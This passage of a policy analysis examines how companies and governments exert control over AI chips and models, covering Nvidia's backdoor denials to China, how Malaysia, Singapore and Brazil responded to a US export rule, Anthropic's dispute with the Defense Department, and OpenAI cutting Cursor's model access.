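Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a company blog post in early August, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports. In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia needed to convince Beijing that its chips had no such controls while persuading Washington that they shouldn't have any. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that the company published the post in English and Chinese and used it to urge American policymakers to drop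 their plans for tracking and disabling chips.

The owner of a chip can test it for years without ruling out a hidden function that responds only to a secret signal, so Nvidia could not back up its denial with proof that the H20 had none. The Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and it did not need evidence of a hidden function to do so. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief said that large H20 orders had not come in that quarter, and she blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

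It is hard to tell how much the security claim contributed, because Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Legal ownership played no part, since a Chinese buyer would have owned its H20s outright. Beijing's influence over its own companies decided the outcome. Few other governments could use such influence the same way, because most have no domestic chip industry to turn to.

Nvidia's later Fleet Intelligence service shows that part of what the regulator feared was technically possible. Customers install the service knowingly, so it doesn't show that Nvidia's denial was false.

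### How host states reacted to the American rule

The November 2026 rule allows penalties against governments as well as companies. BIS may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, tighten export rules for them, and lower their status in the American export system. The Commerce Department can also add countries to the five that already need licences for advanced chips.

Malaysia had good reasons to object to the rule. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Yet two days after BIS published the rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with it, according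 to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he told Malaysian journalists that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules.

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting chips, shows how strongly an American decision influences Malaysia. On 12 November Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he could not see which law would apply if the company bought chips for its own use in data centres. His ministry said the next day that it had not cleared the company, and by 18 November Malaysia was investigating it.

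On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports that the Malaysian ministry then arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host the blacklisted companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court had found that it diverted chips. The United States did not need its own police in Malaysia, because the Malaysian authorities passed its decision on to the operators, who could turn the companies away.

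Malaysia can send officials into any of its data centres, but it does not know who buys the chips. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, in The Straits Times, reports that the minister, Johari, told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and that he asked the United States for a list of buyers. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reported in July 2025 that the country would require permits for American AI chips both entering and leaving. Later accounts mention permits only for chips that leave or pass through, and Johari's complaint suggests that the later accounts are right.

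Malaysia's planned disclosure law would fill some of this gap. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, operators would have to declare only chips subject to American export controls. The law would therefore help Washington enforce its rules more than it would help Malaysia learn about its own computing power. Parliament may not receive the bill until 2027. An analyst warns that colocation operators, which provide the building and power for other companies' servers, may know little about who uses the chips.

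Nvidia already asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. That is just below the 50 per cent at which BIS considers a Chinese company the primary user. Nvidia's sales terms thus imposed some of the controls that Malaysian law lacked, although Nvidia depends on its partners to report honestly on their customers.

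Cost may help explain why Malaysia did not resist. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst-case estimate by the bank CIMB that the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, assuming six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, so Malaysia could absorb that loss more easily than a wider trade conflict with its largest foreign investor.

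Singapore was also cooperative, but complained that Washington had not cooperated in return. Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, but its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the authorities learned only around June that BIS was interested in the same company, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. They then asked for help checking what Megaspeed had declared about its servers, and got very little from the American server maker Supermicro. Teo acknowledged that American investigators may have had reasons to withhold information. Still, if governments don't share their evidence, a customer can tell each of them a different story.

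The exemption for American companies puts Singapore's own operators at a disadvantage. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier system in which local and other foreign companies need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. The exemption may also increase the share of computing power outside the United States that American companies operate. Singapore's ministries responded by seeking "trusted access" for local companies. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* adds that the ministries do not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls.

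Brazil came closest to open disagreement. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*, officials did not rule out negotiating or contesting the US rule restricting chip sales, but they recognised that the United States has broad control over chip supply. The rule had not caused much concern inside the government.

In all these countries, the host state clearly has authority over the buildings and can close them. The United States still prevailed, at least in what governments said, because it controls the next delivery of hardware. These reactions came in the rule's first few weeks, and promising to comply is easy. The 90-day deadline in February 2027 will be a better test, because Malaysia may then have to act against profitable data centres that ignore it.

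### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Firms and governments can also disagree about a model they both helped deploy. Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that the company would keep its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

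The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department up to six months to replace them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in military contracts. Anthropic sued. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's directive and the designation but did not require the department to keep using Claude. In April an appeals court in Washington, also ruling provisionally, declined to suspend a similar designation under another law.

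In the court case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's public-sector business, replied in a sworn declaration that Anthropic did not have the access to do so, and that it could not install an update without the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

If that is correct, Anthropic also could not see whether the military was respecting the two limits, or stop it if it wasn't. The limits depended on the contract, the department's honesty and whatever Claude had learned to refuse in training. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 itself.

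Anthropic could refuse new terms because it owned the model. The department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government some power to direct private production, but blacklisted the company instead. The department could do without Claude because other developers wanted the work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks the same day. It allowed six months for the change, which suggests that replacing a model already in use was still difficult.

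Neither side could make the other do what it wanted. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the department as a customer, and the department had to find another model to keep its freedom of action. The court could protect the company from punishment, but that would not by itself bring its models back into use.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor that uses AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the date.

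SpaceX's purchase gave it Cursor's software, staff and contracts, but not ownership of the OpenAI models that many customers used through Cursor. Those models stayed on servers controlled by OpenAI or its cloud partners. OpenAI therefore had the legal title and the practical means to refuse service without having to find or recover any copies. The possible restraints on OpenAI were its contract with Cursor and any competition authority that objected to one large AI company cutting off another.

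The proposed cutoff date gave Cursor 76 days to prepare. It could move customers to models from xAI or other developers. Cursor would lose some business if cut off, but customers who preferred OpenAI's models could still buy them from OpenAI. A company that had built its product on one developer's model and had no substitute ready would be in a much weaker position, even if it owned its software and chips.
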